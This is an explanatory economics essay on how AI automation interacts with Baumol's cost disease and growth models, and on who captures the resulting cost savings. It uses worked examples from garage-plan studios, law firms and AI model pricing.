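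Two things make the condition easier to meet. If people get better at the tasks they keep, h can fall without any further automation. And if the elasticity between tasks is above zero, producers can lean more heavily on the tasks that machines do. When machine work is free and all tasks start out equally costly, the model gives a cost proportional to

w·(1−β)^(1/(1−σ))

where β is the fraction of tasks that machines do and σ is the elasticity between tasks. The fraction left to people, 1−β, then has to shrink at a rate of (1−σ)·g. With σ at 0.3 and wages growing by 2 percent, that is 1.4 percent a year.

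Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. Between 1987 and 2017, the figure was 1.6 percent in retail trade and 4.2 percent in computer manufacturing. They give no estimate for schools or hospitals. Most machine work was far from free in these years, so a rate slightly above 1.4 percent would not have been enough to keep costs level.

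### Automation since 1950

These estimates come from an attempt to measure how much of past growth automation caused. Jones and Tonetti begin by asking when a firm replaces a person with a machine. It does so as soon as the machine is equally cheap, so on the day of the switch the firm saves nothing. It gains later, because machines keep improving and people improve slowly. Productivity growth is therefore

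g = b + s·d

Here g is the growth of multifactor productivity, s is the share of income that goes to machines and other capital, and d is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline b covers people's own improvement and everything else. For American private business since 1950, the estimates are −0.1 percent a year for b, 0.35 for s and 3.6 percentage points for d, which together give the observed growth of about 1.2 percent. Nearly all of that growth comes from machines improving faster than people.

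To separate b from d, the economists needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which no statistical agency records. They used the Deep Research tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT to list, for each sector, a hundred or more tasks that the sector has always needed and that people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in 1957, 1967 and so on. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The economists call this a "heroic measurement". They also assume that the tasks firms automate take at least as much labor as the average task still left to people.

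They then calculated what would have happened if firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never given them a new task. At least 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that the share of income going to capital would have fallen from the actual 42 percent to almost nothing. Further improvements would then have added little to productivity, since people would still have done the other two thirds of the tasks.

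The losses are smaller in individual sectors, partly because most of those calculations assume that automation continued until 1987. They range from 20 percent of growth in computer manufacturing to 57 percent in car making. Software publishing and retail trade each lose half.

The 87 percent figure for lost growth falls to 57 percent if the elasticity between tasks is 0.1, and rises to 134 percent if it is 0.5, which means productivity would have declined. The figure depends even more on ChatGPT's automation dates, which include estimates of what machines could do in 1957. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and the paper gives no figure for lost growth. Although the exact percentage is uncertain, the result fits the tutor's arithmetic, in which a service that automates once and then stops gets one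 saving.

### Free software and two simulated futures

The same model shows how little a single perfect technology can add. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP (the value of everything an economy produces), and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent, the figure Jones (2026) gives in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. If the elasticity is 0.3, the gain is 0.9 percent. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do, at half of labor income, or a third of GDP. Doing all of it for free would raise GDP by just under a fifth. In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of Jones's essay, replacing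 half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to the journal's managing editor in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives that number if the elasticity is 0.2.

These gains are much smaller than the tutor's 60 percent saving, mainly because the two calculations treat freed labor differently. The tutor can use the free time to teach other pupils. The GDP calculation holds the output of all the other tasks fixed, as if displaced workers did nothing. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the labor in those tasks would double, and the same production function would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 19. Displaced workers need time to retrain, so 19 percent may describe the first years better, but it is too low for the long run.

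To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including some in research, which speeds up the next round of improvements. In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with steady growth.

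In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so that date only marks when the equations stop describing a real economy. In a newer run that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent.

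Income explodes in the fast simulation only if machines eventually take over every essential task. If people always keep 3 percent of the tasks, growth in both simulations eventually falls toward 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the economists assume people improve. The cost disease then returns for the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that bottlenecks could restrain growth, and that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. In the slower simulation, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are almost identical for 75 years, so for decades no one could tell from growth statistics which path the economy was on.

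### How soon the last tasks might fall

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Their critics mostly accept the logic of weak links but expect machines to take over such work much sooner.

One of them, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, heard Jones speak and replied in July 2026. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Historically, machines have taken over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, a pattern that leaves a long tail of difficult ones. The blogger argues that this pattern comes from an age when each machine could do only one job. AI systems now carry what they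 learn from one task to another, and Jones's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, hardly reflect this. Once no weak link needs human labor, the difficulty of substituting one task for another no longer holds growth back in the way Jones describes, and growth is limited instead by scarce energy and other physical constraints.

The blogger cites evidence that AI systems are completing ever longer tasks and quickly catching up with people on cognitive benchmarks. Extending this trend to kindergartens and building sites also requires capable robots, and for that the blogger relies on early demonstrations of robot dexterity. If the robots arrive as soon as the blogger expects, Jones and Tonetti's own model would produce much faster growth.

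Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes how the model represents innovation. In the model, every new idea improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. The model also does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment, to the slowly growing supply of human labor. AI might also help people do the bottleneck tasks better instead of replacing them. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

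The argument about targeted research is weaker for services than for the economy as a whole. Hospitals and schools have had strong reasons to save labor for as long as their costs have been rising, and anyone who could halve a nurse's workload without harming patients would have made a fortune, but these incentives did not produce the technology. AI could make such research succeed more often, but that argument depends on AI's capabilities rather than on incentives.

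In other models, weak links do not guarantee slow growth. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as they gather data. The economy moves toward full automation even when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, because the spread of machines to new tasks outweighs the Baumol effect. This result requires that more data can improve machines at every task without limit. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

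*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' predictions differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Bayesian Investor, by contrast, attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones to different views of when capable robots will arrive.

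The blogger's concession that care for people with dementia may resist automation matters more for the price of services than the growth forecast does. The blogger writes that a growing economy does not need this care, but families still need it. In Baumol's model, the relative price of care would double about every 2.6 years if productivity in making goods grew by 30 percent a year and carers' productivity did not grow. Explosive growth would therefore cause the worst cost disease on record in the services that AI could not do, as long as carers' pay kept up with the rest of the economy. Their pay might not keep up if many people who had lost other work applied for carers' jobs.

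### When machines can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) examines an economy in which AI with enough computing power can do all valuable work. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. Baumol's mechanism then stops, because it depends on employers in other sectors paying ever more for human labor. For example, a tutor whom an AI system could replace for $3 an hour would have no better-paid job to move to.

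Services would still cost something. A robot barber needs electricity and a shop, and no machine can produce more land in the center of a city. Prices would depend increasingly on land and other things that nobody can reproduce.

Economists often suppose that the owners of such scarce things would then collect most of the gains as rent. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that this need not happen. Song's model has three things to buy: a good that AI makes ever cheaper, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else, whose price is set at 1. Total rent on the fixed good is

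p·S = (β/γ)·(M − q·X)

where p is its price and S its quantity. M stands for the economy's other resources, and q·X for what people spend on the automated good. The ratio β/γ shows how much people value the fixed good relative to everything else.

Suppose M is 100, β and γ are equal, and people spend 60 on automated goods. The rent on land is then 40. If AI makes those goods so cheap that people can buy all they want for 20, the rent doubles to 80 because they have more money left to bid for land. But if people respond to the lower prices by buying so much more that they spend 70, the rent falls to 30. Cheaper automated goods therefore raise the rent on land only if people spend less on those goods in total.

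In Song's model, a fixed stock of computer chips can lose nearly all its rent if better software gets more work out of each chip, but the rent persists if the number of chips strictly limits output. The model is purely theoretical, with invented numbers and one scarce good, and it assumes that competition pushes the price of the automated good down to its cost.

Human attention is scarce as well. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay from a research organization that studies advanced AI, starts from goods that are only worth having because a person makes them, such as live concerts. It gives a simple formula for what a consumer enjoys:

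u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose goods made by machines can contribute up to ten units of enjoyment and goods made by people only one. As machines make more, doubling their output again adds almost no enjoyment, while one more concert by human performers adds as much as before. Consumers end up spending nearly all their income on human performers, even though they could live happily without them.

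The essay then argues that this probably won't happen. Going to a concert takes an evening, and the better the machine-made alternatives become, the more a listener gives up by going. Inventors also keep finding new things for people to want. Coca-Cola's original recipe fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than 20 percent today because rivals introduced many new drinks. Arts, entertainment and recreation now account for 1.1 percent of American GDP, less than mining. The soda analogy may be weak, since people may care more about who plays the piano than about who bottles their drink. Still, the essay gives good reason to doubt that a taste for human company will by itself keep most services expensive.

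### AI in service work so far

If the task model is right, AI should save time on some tasks while the remaining tasks increasingly limit what people get done. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, yet Jones points out that there are more of them today. Reading scans is only one of their tasks. The number of radiologists alone doesn't show how much time AI saves them.

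Scientific research is another of Jones's examples. A computer can do complex calculations quickly, but people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

When someone is responsible for the result, the time needed to check AI's work limits how much time it saves. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report, and AI can draft it in minutes, but finding the draft's mistakes takes six hours. AI then saves at most four hours, however fast it drafts.

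*How close is AI to taking my job*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, recommends trying AI agents on work that staff have already done, because benchmarks all seem to run into the same bottlenecks. Even if an AI system's reports averaged 80 percent of the standard expected of an employee, the system could not take over 80 percent of the job, because somebody would still have to find the parts that fell short.

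Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices, estimated 0.7. One reason for caution, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* also raises, is that most measured savings come from tasks that are relatively easy for AI.

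In 2024, Doyle and Baumann's *AI: A cure for Baumol's disease?* examined whether generative AI could counteract rising costs in film, television and other media, which rely on creative work that is hard to mechanize.

Live musicians have competed with recordings for more than a century. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* reports that the United States has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850, even though anyone can hear the best recordings almost for free. According to the essay, the country also still has 1.9 million waiters, although restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, and expensive restaurants are the least likely to use the tablets. In both cases, customers seem to regard the person as part of what they are buying.

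A reader's comment under the essay casts doubt on how well musicians have fared. The American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, but the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person. Recordings seem to have replaced much of the work live musicians once did, including accompanying silent films. Audiences still pay for the live performances that remain, and a quartet still needs four players.

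## Who keeps the saving when a service becomes cheaper to produce

In the calculation, the tutor's lessons became cheaper for parents only because the price was set to fall with the cost. A real tutor whose costs fell by 60 percent could leave the price at $100 and keep the difference. Pass-through is the share of a change in cost that shows up in the price the customer pays. It varies widely between markets and can be zero.

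### One saving and three prices

Suppose an architecture studio draws plans for garages. Each set costs $1,000 to produce, mostly in staff time, and sells for $1,250. AI then cuts the cost to $400.

How far the studio lowers its price depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a price change. At an elasticity of 5, a price cut of 1 percent brings in about 5 percent more orders. A firm that sets its own price earns the most when

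p·(1 − 1/ε) = c

Here p is the price, c is the cost of one more job and ε is the elasticity of demand. A price of $1,250 and a cost of $1,000 imply an elasticity of 5. If the elasticity is 5 at every price, the studio's most profitable price after AI cuts the cost to $400 is 400/0.8, or $500. The studio still keeps 20 percent of the price, but that is now $100 instead of $250. Each client saves $750 and the cost falls by $600, so pass-through is 125 percent.

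An elasticity of 5 makes sense as a measure of how readily clients switch between studios. It can't describe a whole city's demand for garage plans, because it would mean 98 times as many orders at $500. If every studio uses the same AI and charges $500, none takes clients from the others. If clients' total spending on plans stays the same, they order 2.5 times as many and the studios' total profit doesn't change. If they order no more plans than before, profit falls by 60 percent.

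Now suppose the studio has no rivals and its demand curve is a straight line. Nobody pays more than $1,500, and every dollar below that brings one more client a year, so the studio has 250 clients at $1,250. A monopolist with this kind of demand maximizes profit by setting its price halfway between its cost per client and the highest price anyone would pay. When the studio's cost falls from $1,000 to $400, its best price falls from $1,250 to $950, which is a pass-through of 50 percent. The studio now has 550 clients, and its yearly profit rises from $62,500 to $302,500.

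Before AI, the studio's cost, its price and its clients' response to a small price change were the same in both markets, with an elasticity of 5 at $1,250. Under straight-line demand, however, clients become less sensitive as the price falls, and at $950 the elasticity is only 1.7. Past data on small price changes are therefore a poor guide to what happens when AI cuts a cost by more than half.

Sometimes a contract or a regulator fixes the price. If a city has agreed to pay $1,250 for each set of plans, the studio keeps the whole $600 saving until the contract runs out. Insurers' fixed payments for medical billing codes can have the same effect.

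| Market | New price | Pass-through | Client saves per job | Studio's margin per job (before: $250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity of demand | $500 | 125% | $750 | $100 |
| Monopolist, straight-line demand | $950 | 50% | $300 | $550 |
| Fixed fee | $1,250 | 0% | $0 | $850 |

### Customers with somewhere else to go

Rivals protect customers best when they have the same technology. A studio that gets AI before the others can charge just under $1,250 and win clients from studios that still spend $1,000 on each job, but it loses this advantage when they catch up. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, describe a market in which anyone can sell a generic AI version of a service at cost. An established firm can then charge more only to the extent that its version is better. If rivals sell AI-made garage plans for $400 and clients think the studio's plans are worth 25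 percent more, the studio can charge $500.

Clients can also do the work themselves. If an AI subscription and a weekend of measuring and checking cost a homeowner $300, she is unlikely to pay a studio $950 for the same plans. She may still pay somewhat more than $300 for a firm that will take responsibility for its mistakes.

Neither alternative helps much if customers can't tell good work from bad. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, call legal work a credence good, meaning its quality is hard for clients to judge even afterwards. A client who wins a case may have won because of the lawyer or in spite of them. So clients look for signs of quality that a cheap newcomer lacks, such as a degree from a prestigious law school. They also have reason to be wary of newcomers, since DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" that turned out to be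 no substitute for a human one.

### Owners of the service firm

Owners can keep a saving for longer if clients trust the firm's name, if the firm knows their business well, or if switching is a nuisance. Some premium firms may raise their prices as the clients who care most about price leave for cheaper alternatives.

Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily make service firms more profitable. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models an AI developer that sells to two competing firms. Each firm pays the developer to fine-tune an AI model (train it further on the firm's own data) and again each time a customer uses it. As computing gets cheaper, the developer's profit rises and customers are better off, but the firms' profits may fall. Earlier research on information technology suggests this can happen because cheaper technology can push firms into costly competition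 over quality.

In the same model, a government that makes the two firms compete harder on price helps their customers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices reduce what a firm earns from a better product, so it may spend less on fine-tuning and quality may drop. Policies that make quality easier to compare always help customers, although they reduce the service firms' profits.

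### Licenses

Suppose the city accepts garage plans only if a licensed architect has signed them. An AI company could not sell finished plans to homeowners for $400, however good the plans were. Licensed architects could still undercut one another and bring the price down toward $500. A license requirement stops outsiders from capturing the saving, but license holders keep it only if there are few of them or they avoid competing on price. If they work for firms, how much of the saving they get depends on their bargaining power with their employers.

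American laws against the unauthorized practice of law are one such barrier. They forbid people without a license to apply legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances, and in some states a violation is a felony. Legal scholars disagree about how the laws apply to AI, because they were written before it existed. Some argue that the laws don't cover AI, either because it isn't a person who can exercise legal judgment or because a chatbot only supplies information, as a printed guide does. A company that sells AI legal advice directly to the public still risks fines and criminal charges.

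Curl and colleagues give the example of Upsolve, a nonprofit that wanted to help New Yorkers sued by debt collectors. More than 70 percent of defendants in such cases lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a checkbox form for responding, but one box asks about "laches", the defense that a creditor waited too long to sue. Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. The court agreed, but an appeals court threw out its order because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. An AI system could explain the form to anyone at almost no cost, but whoever offered it would face the same legal risk.

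LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced lawsuits of this kind in several states since 2011. It compensated customers and changed its business model after a case in Missouri, and four years later it accepted conditions from the North Carolina State Bar.

Most states also restrict who may own a law firm or share its fees. Much of what small firms charge pays for things other than legal work. In a 2017 survey that Curl and colleagues cite, lawyers were paid for only 1.6 hours of an eight-hour day and spent much of the rest finding clients, doing paperwork and collecting payment. Clients paid an average of $260 an hour. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield estimates that large businesses with central billing and marketing could offer the same services for $30 to $50 an hour, but ownership rules deter them from forming.

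Utah and Arizona have loosened these rules. Arizona abolished its limits on ownership and fee-sharing, while Utah lets organizations apply for exemptions from both the ownership rules and the ban on unlicensed practice. Although Utah's regulator received only twenty complaints in total, lawyers and business groups asked the supreme courts of both states to restrict the experiments. Arizona's court refused, and the number of authorized organizations there grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's court raised the entry requirements, and the number fell from 39 to 11. These counts show that organizations want to enter the market when the law allows it, but not whether clients pay less.

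Licensing also screens out some incompetent sellers, which helps customers who can't judge quality themselves. As a compromise, some reformers propose letting people with less training than a lawyer do certain legal work, as nurse practitioners do some of the work of doctors. Seven states have adopted a version of this, and ten more are considering one.

### Suppliers of AI models

If a few companies controlled the only AI models that could do a service, they could raise their fees until they kept most of the saving. How much of the increase customers paid would depend on demand and on how the service was priced. Suppose the AI supplier charges the garage studio another $100 per job. The price of the plans rises by $125 if demand has constant elasticity, and by $50 if the studio is a monopoly facing straight-line demand. Under a fixed fee, the studio pays the full $100.

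AI suppliers have not been able to keep the price of a given ability high. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year. It fell fastest, by 66 percent a quarter, when a level of performance was new, and the decline slowed to 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

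Posted prices show a slower decline. Suppliers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 AI models. An index that followed each existing model's price fell by 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. An index that also adjusted for capability, estimated from benchmark scores, fell by about 40 percent a year. The second rate ranges from 29 to 59 percent, depending on how Zhu treats score errors and benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

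Suppliers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a more capable one at a similar price. All of the decline in Zhu's main index came in 2025, with none in the first seven months of 2026.

The estimates of a 40 percent fall and a 13-fold fall (92 percent) differ partly because the studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cost of a whole answer from the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu averages the price per token across the market. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but had data on too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's result. Roodman and Bye's measure is probably the better guide for the garage studio, which needs only a model good enough to draw a garage. A firm that always buys the newest model gets a more capable one each year but doesn't necessarily spend less.

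Published prices also miss changes in contracts. Murphy (2026), in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t*, describes the software company Pylon, whose yearly bill from Anthropic was set to rise from about $400,000 to $1.4 million. The increase came from the company being about to pass 150 users, when it would have to move to a plan that charged separately for every token, and not from a sudden rise in its staff's use of AI.

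In the second half of 2026, the prices that businesses actually paid for AI models fell sharply. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data dropped by 54 percent between late May and October, to less than $1 per million tokens. Another index, built by the payments company Ramp from businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, was 48 percent below its February peak. Both AI companies had cut their prices, but the indices overstate how much the price of any one model fell, because customers had also switched to cheaper models. Ramp's economist said that billions of dollars of spending could move to another provider within a month of a new release.

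Customers can switch easily because the leading companies are never far ahead. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented computers. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier, and concluded that a company could not easily keep a market advantage from a fixed level of ability. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models are a smaller threat than they appear, because the leading companies' own models also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This helps those companies keep their market share, but their customers still pay less.

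The market has also become less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that this index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is like going from slightly more than two equal competitors to nearly five.

Little in the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that they are keeping the saving. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To break even on the same sales, it would have needed to charge about twice as much. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the jump in revenue partly to aggressive price cuts. Anthropic came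 much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Its adjusted operating margin was 15 percent.

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that prices may have fallen partly because investors are subsidizing users. If so, investors are paying for some of customers' current saving, and prices could rise when they want a return. However, part of the AI companies' losses comes from research and training future models, so the losses don't prove that the companies lose money on each answer they sell.

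Much of the money goes to whoever supplies the computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, more than half of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of renting AI chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell. AI companies were paying more for their main input and charging less for their product. This fits Song's point that chip owners can collect rent when the number of chips strictly limits output. If chip makers catch up with demand, that rent should shrink too.

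### When both sides of a dispute buy more work

A saving can also disappear without anyone keeping it. Suppose two companies are in a legal dispute over $4,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done on the case. If an hour of work costs $100, each side buys ten hours, because an eleventh would raise its chance from 50 to only 52.4 percent, which is worth $95. If AI cuts the cost of an hour's worth of work to $40, each side buys 25 hours' worth, spends $1,000 as before and still has an even chance of winning. In this model each side always spends a quarter of the amount in dispute, however cheap the work becomes.

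Curl and colleagues think American litigation often works like this. Before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents the other side requests. Digital search made reviewing documents much quicker, but there were also far more to review, and lawyers learned to request too many or to bury opponents in irrelevant ones. By one estimate, the parties exchanged more than a thousand pages for every page a court eventually saw. Among America's 200 largest companies, average yearly litigation costs rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. The cost figures come from large cases and don't isolate the effect of digital documents.

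Agreements to merge or buy companies grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. Some of the added length may be worth paying for, since it can cover new legal risks. The argument also doesn't apply to services where the client has no opponent, such as writing a will or drawing up plans for a garage.

Even if the parties stop adding work, judges still have to read what they file. One scholar whom Curl and colleagues cite expects AI to increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Plaintiffs who face long delays may settle for less, so cheaper filings could leave them with worse results.

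### When the saving leaves town

Banerjee and Wang describe another way for firms to lose what they save. In 1989, Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed that factories can be profitable together when none would be profitable alone, because each factory's workers buy the others' products. They called this a big push. In Banerjee and Wang's reverse version, local service firms all have access to AI and choose between keeping a team that works with it and replacing the team with AI. Firms that replace their teams save wages but pay more to an AI supplier elsewhere, and local people have less to spend.

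Suppose a town has many service firms, and each can either keep a team of workers for $100,000 a year or have AI do all the work. The workers spend half their wages at the town's service firms, and clients from outside the town spend $220,000 a year at each firm. Each firm therefore has yearly sales of $270,000 if every firm keeps its team and $220,000 if none does. A firm with a team pays 10 percent of its sales for AI, and a firm without one pays 50 percent. The table shows one firm's yearly profit.

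| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | $143,000 | $98,000 |
| This firm automates | $135,000 | $110,000 |

A firm does best by doing what the others do. If all keep their teams, none gains by automating. If all automate, each saves $100,000 in wages but makes $33,000 less profit than if all had kept their teams, because its AI fees are $83,000 higher and its sales $50,000 lower. A firm that then rebuilt its team alone would cut its profit to $98,000. Customers don't gain from automation either. In both cases firms charge as much as competition from generic AI allows, so the price for a given quality stays the same.

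Local ownership of the firms doesn't solve the problem, because the fees still go to the AI supplier. Falling wages make the trap less likely because rebuilding a team becomes cheaper. Banerjee and Wang propose charging firms that automate and paying the money to firms that keep their teams. Once every firm has a team again, the payments stop.

The trap exists only under certain conditions. If AI working alone becomes good enough, automating is the best choice whatever the others do. If workers quickly find other jobs in the town, local spending hardly falls. Banerjee and Wang offer no evidence that any town is in the trap. Money that leaves the town also becomes income elsewhere, so a town that buys AI may lose while gains go to the places where its suppliers and their shareholders spend their income.

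## Prices in law and accounting

AI should make legal services relatively cheaper if it raises lawyers' productivity fast enough, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *Has Law Become Stagnant?* argues from Baumol's theory. So far, however, American legal fees have kept rising. The producer price index for legal services, which tracks what lawyers charge, rose 6.3 percent in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026). Overall producer prices rose 5.4 percent in the year to August, and consumer prices rose 3.4 percent in the year to July. The price households pay for legal services rose 6.0 percent in 2025, after rises of between 4 and 8 percent in each of the previous three years, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* (2026).

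Between March 2025 and March 2026, fees for business, employment, real estate and negligence work rose by about 7.5 to 9.5 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index* (2026). Fees for wills, estate planning and probate (settling a dead person's estate) rose by 3.6 percent. Software may have held these fees down, because a simple will is a fairly standard document and people can easily use software instead of a lawyer, but one year of preliminary figures is weak evidence.

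The indices could also miss some savings. If AI cuts the hours a job takes while the hourly rate goes up, the client's bill may fall even though an index based on hourly rates rises.

### Three choices that AI changes

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, explain why cheaper expertise need not lower professional fees. They separate the legal market into three choices: whether a person hires a lawyer, whether a company does its own legal work, and which outside firm a company uses. All three work for micro1, which produces legal AI benchmarks, but their findings on courts, employment and revenue do not depend on those benchmarks.

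Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000 for a case and wins 70 percent of the time. People who represent themselves win 40 percent of the time and spend time and effort worth $2,000 on the court papers. Someone with a $4,000 claim will give up, because representing themselves would win them $1,600 on average, less than the $2,000 of effort. Someone with a $12,000 claim will hire the lawyer, which leaves an expected $3,400, compared with $2,800 for representing themselves. Only people with claims between $5,000 and $10,000 do best by representing themselves.

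If AI halves the effort of writing the papers, that range widens to between $2,500 and about $13,300. The people with the $4,000 and $12,000 claims now both represent themselves, but only the second would otherwise have hired a lawyer. The first would not have sued. The example assumes that AI doesn't change the chances of winning, although it could.

A company compares an outside firm's fee with the cost of doing the work itself. In-house work has a fixed yearly cost F, such as a lawyer's salary, and a cost c for each job. If the outside firm charges p per job, doing the work in-house is cheaper when the company needs more than

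q* = F / (p − c)

jobs a year. With a fixed cost of $120,000, a cost of $400 per contract and an outside fee of $1,000, the threshold is 200 contracts. If AI cuts the in-house cost to $200 per contract, the threshold falls to 150, and a company with 180 contracts a year should bring the work in-house. But if outside firms also use AI and lower their fee to $600, the threshold rises to 300. AI can therefore move work in either direction.

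For legal work it does not do in-house, a company chooses between a premium firm and a cheaper rival. It may also forbid the firm to use AI on some matters, out of concern about mistakes or confidentiality. In the model, a client allows AI if the benefit exceeds the expected loss, which grows with the value of the matter. A client who expects AI to save $5,000 and puts the expected loss at 1 percent of the matter's value would allow it only on matters worth up to $500,000. Premium firms may do much of their work on larger matters, so they may have fewer chances to use AI.

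### How better rivals can raise a premium firm's price

Suppose a premium law firm charges every client the same hourly rate, and each hour costs it $400 to supply. Clients can easily move routine contract work to another firm, but it is hard to move work such as a takeover on which the client's future depends. The table shows how many hours the firm can sell at two possible rates.

| | At $800 an hour | At $1,000 an hour |
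|---|---|---|
| Takeover work | 100 hours | 90 hours |
| Routine work before rivals improve | 100 hours | 20 hours |
| Profit before rivals improve | $80,000 | $66,000 |
| Routine work after rivals improve | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| Profit after rivals improve | $56,000 | $58,800 |

At first the premium firm earns more by charging $800 an hour than $1,000, because the higher rate would drive away most of its routine work. Cheaper firms then adopt AI and win 60 percent of that routine work, whichever rate the premium firm charges. The premium firm now has less to lose by raising its rate, so it charges $1,000. Its hours fall from 200 to 98, and its profit by more than a quarter. Its remaining clients pay 25 percent more per hour, although their alternatives are no worse than before.

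In the researchers' version, each kind of work shrinks by a constant percentage for every extra dollar on the hourly rate. If the premium firm doesn't use AI, its most profitable rate satisfies

p − m = (D₁ + D₂) / (λ₁·D₁ + λ₂·D₂)

Here p is the hourly rate and m is the cost of an hour. D₁ and D₂ are the hours of takeover and routine work that clients buy at that rate, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of those hours that the firm loses when it raises the rate by a dollar. Suppose λ₁ is 0.1 percent and λ₂ is 0.5 percent. If clients buy equal hours of each kind of work, the firm charges $333 an hour above its cost. If takeovers make up 80 percent of the hours, it charges $556 above its cost.

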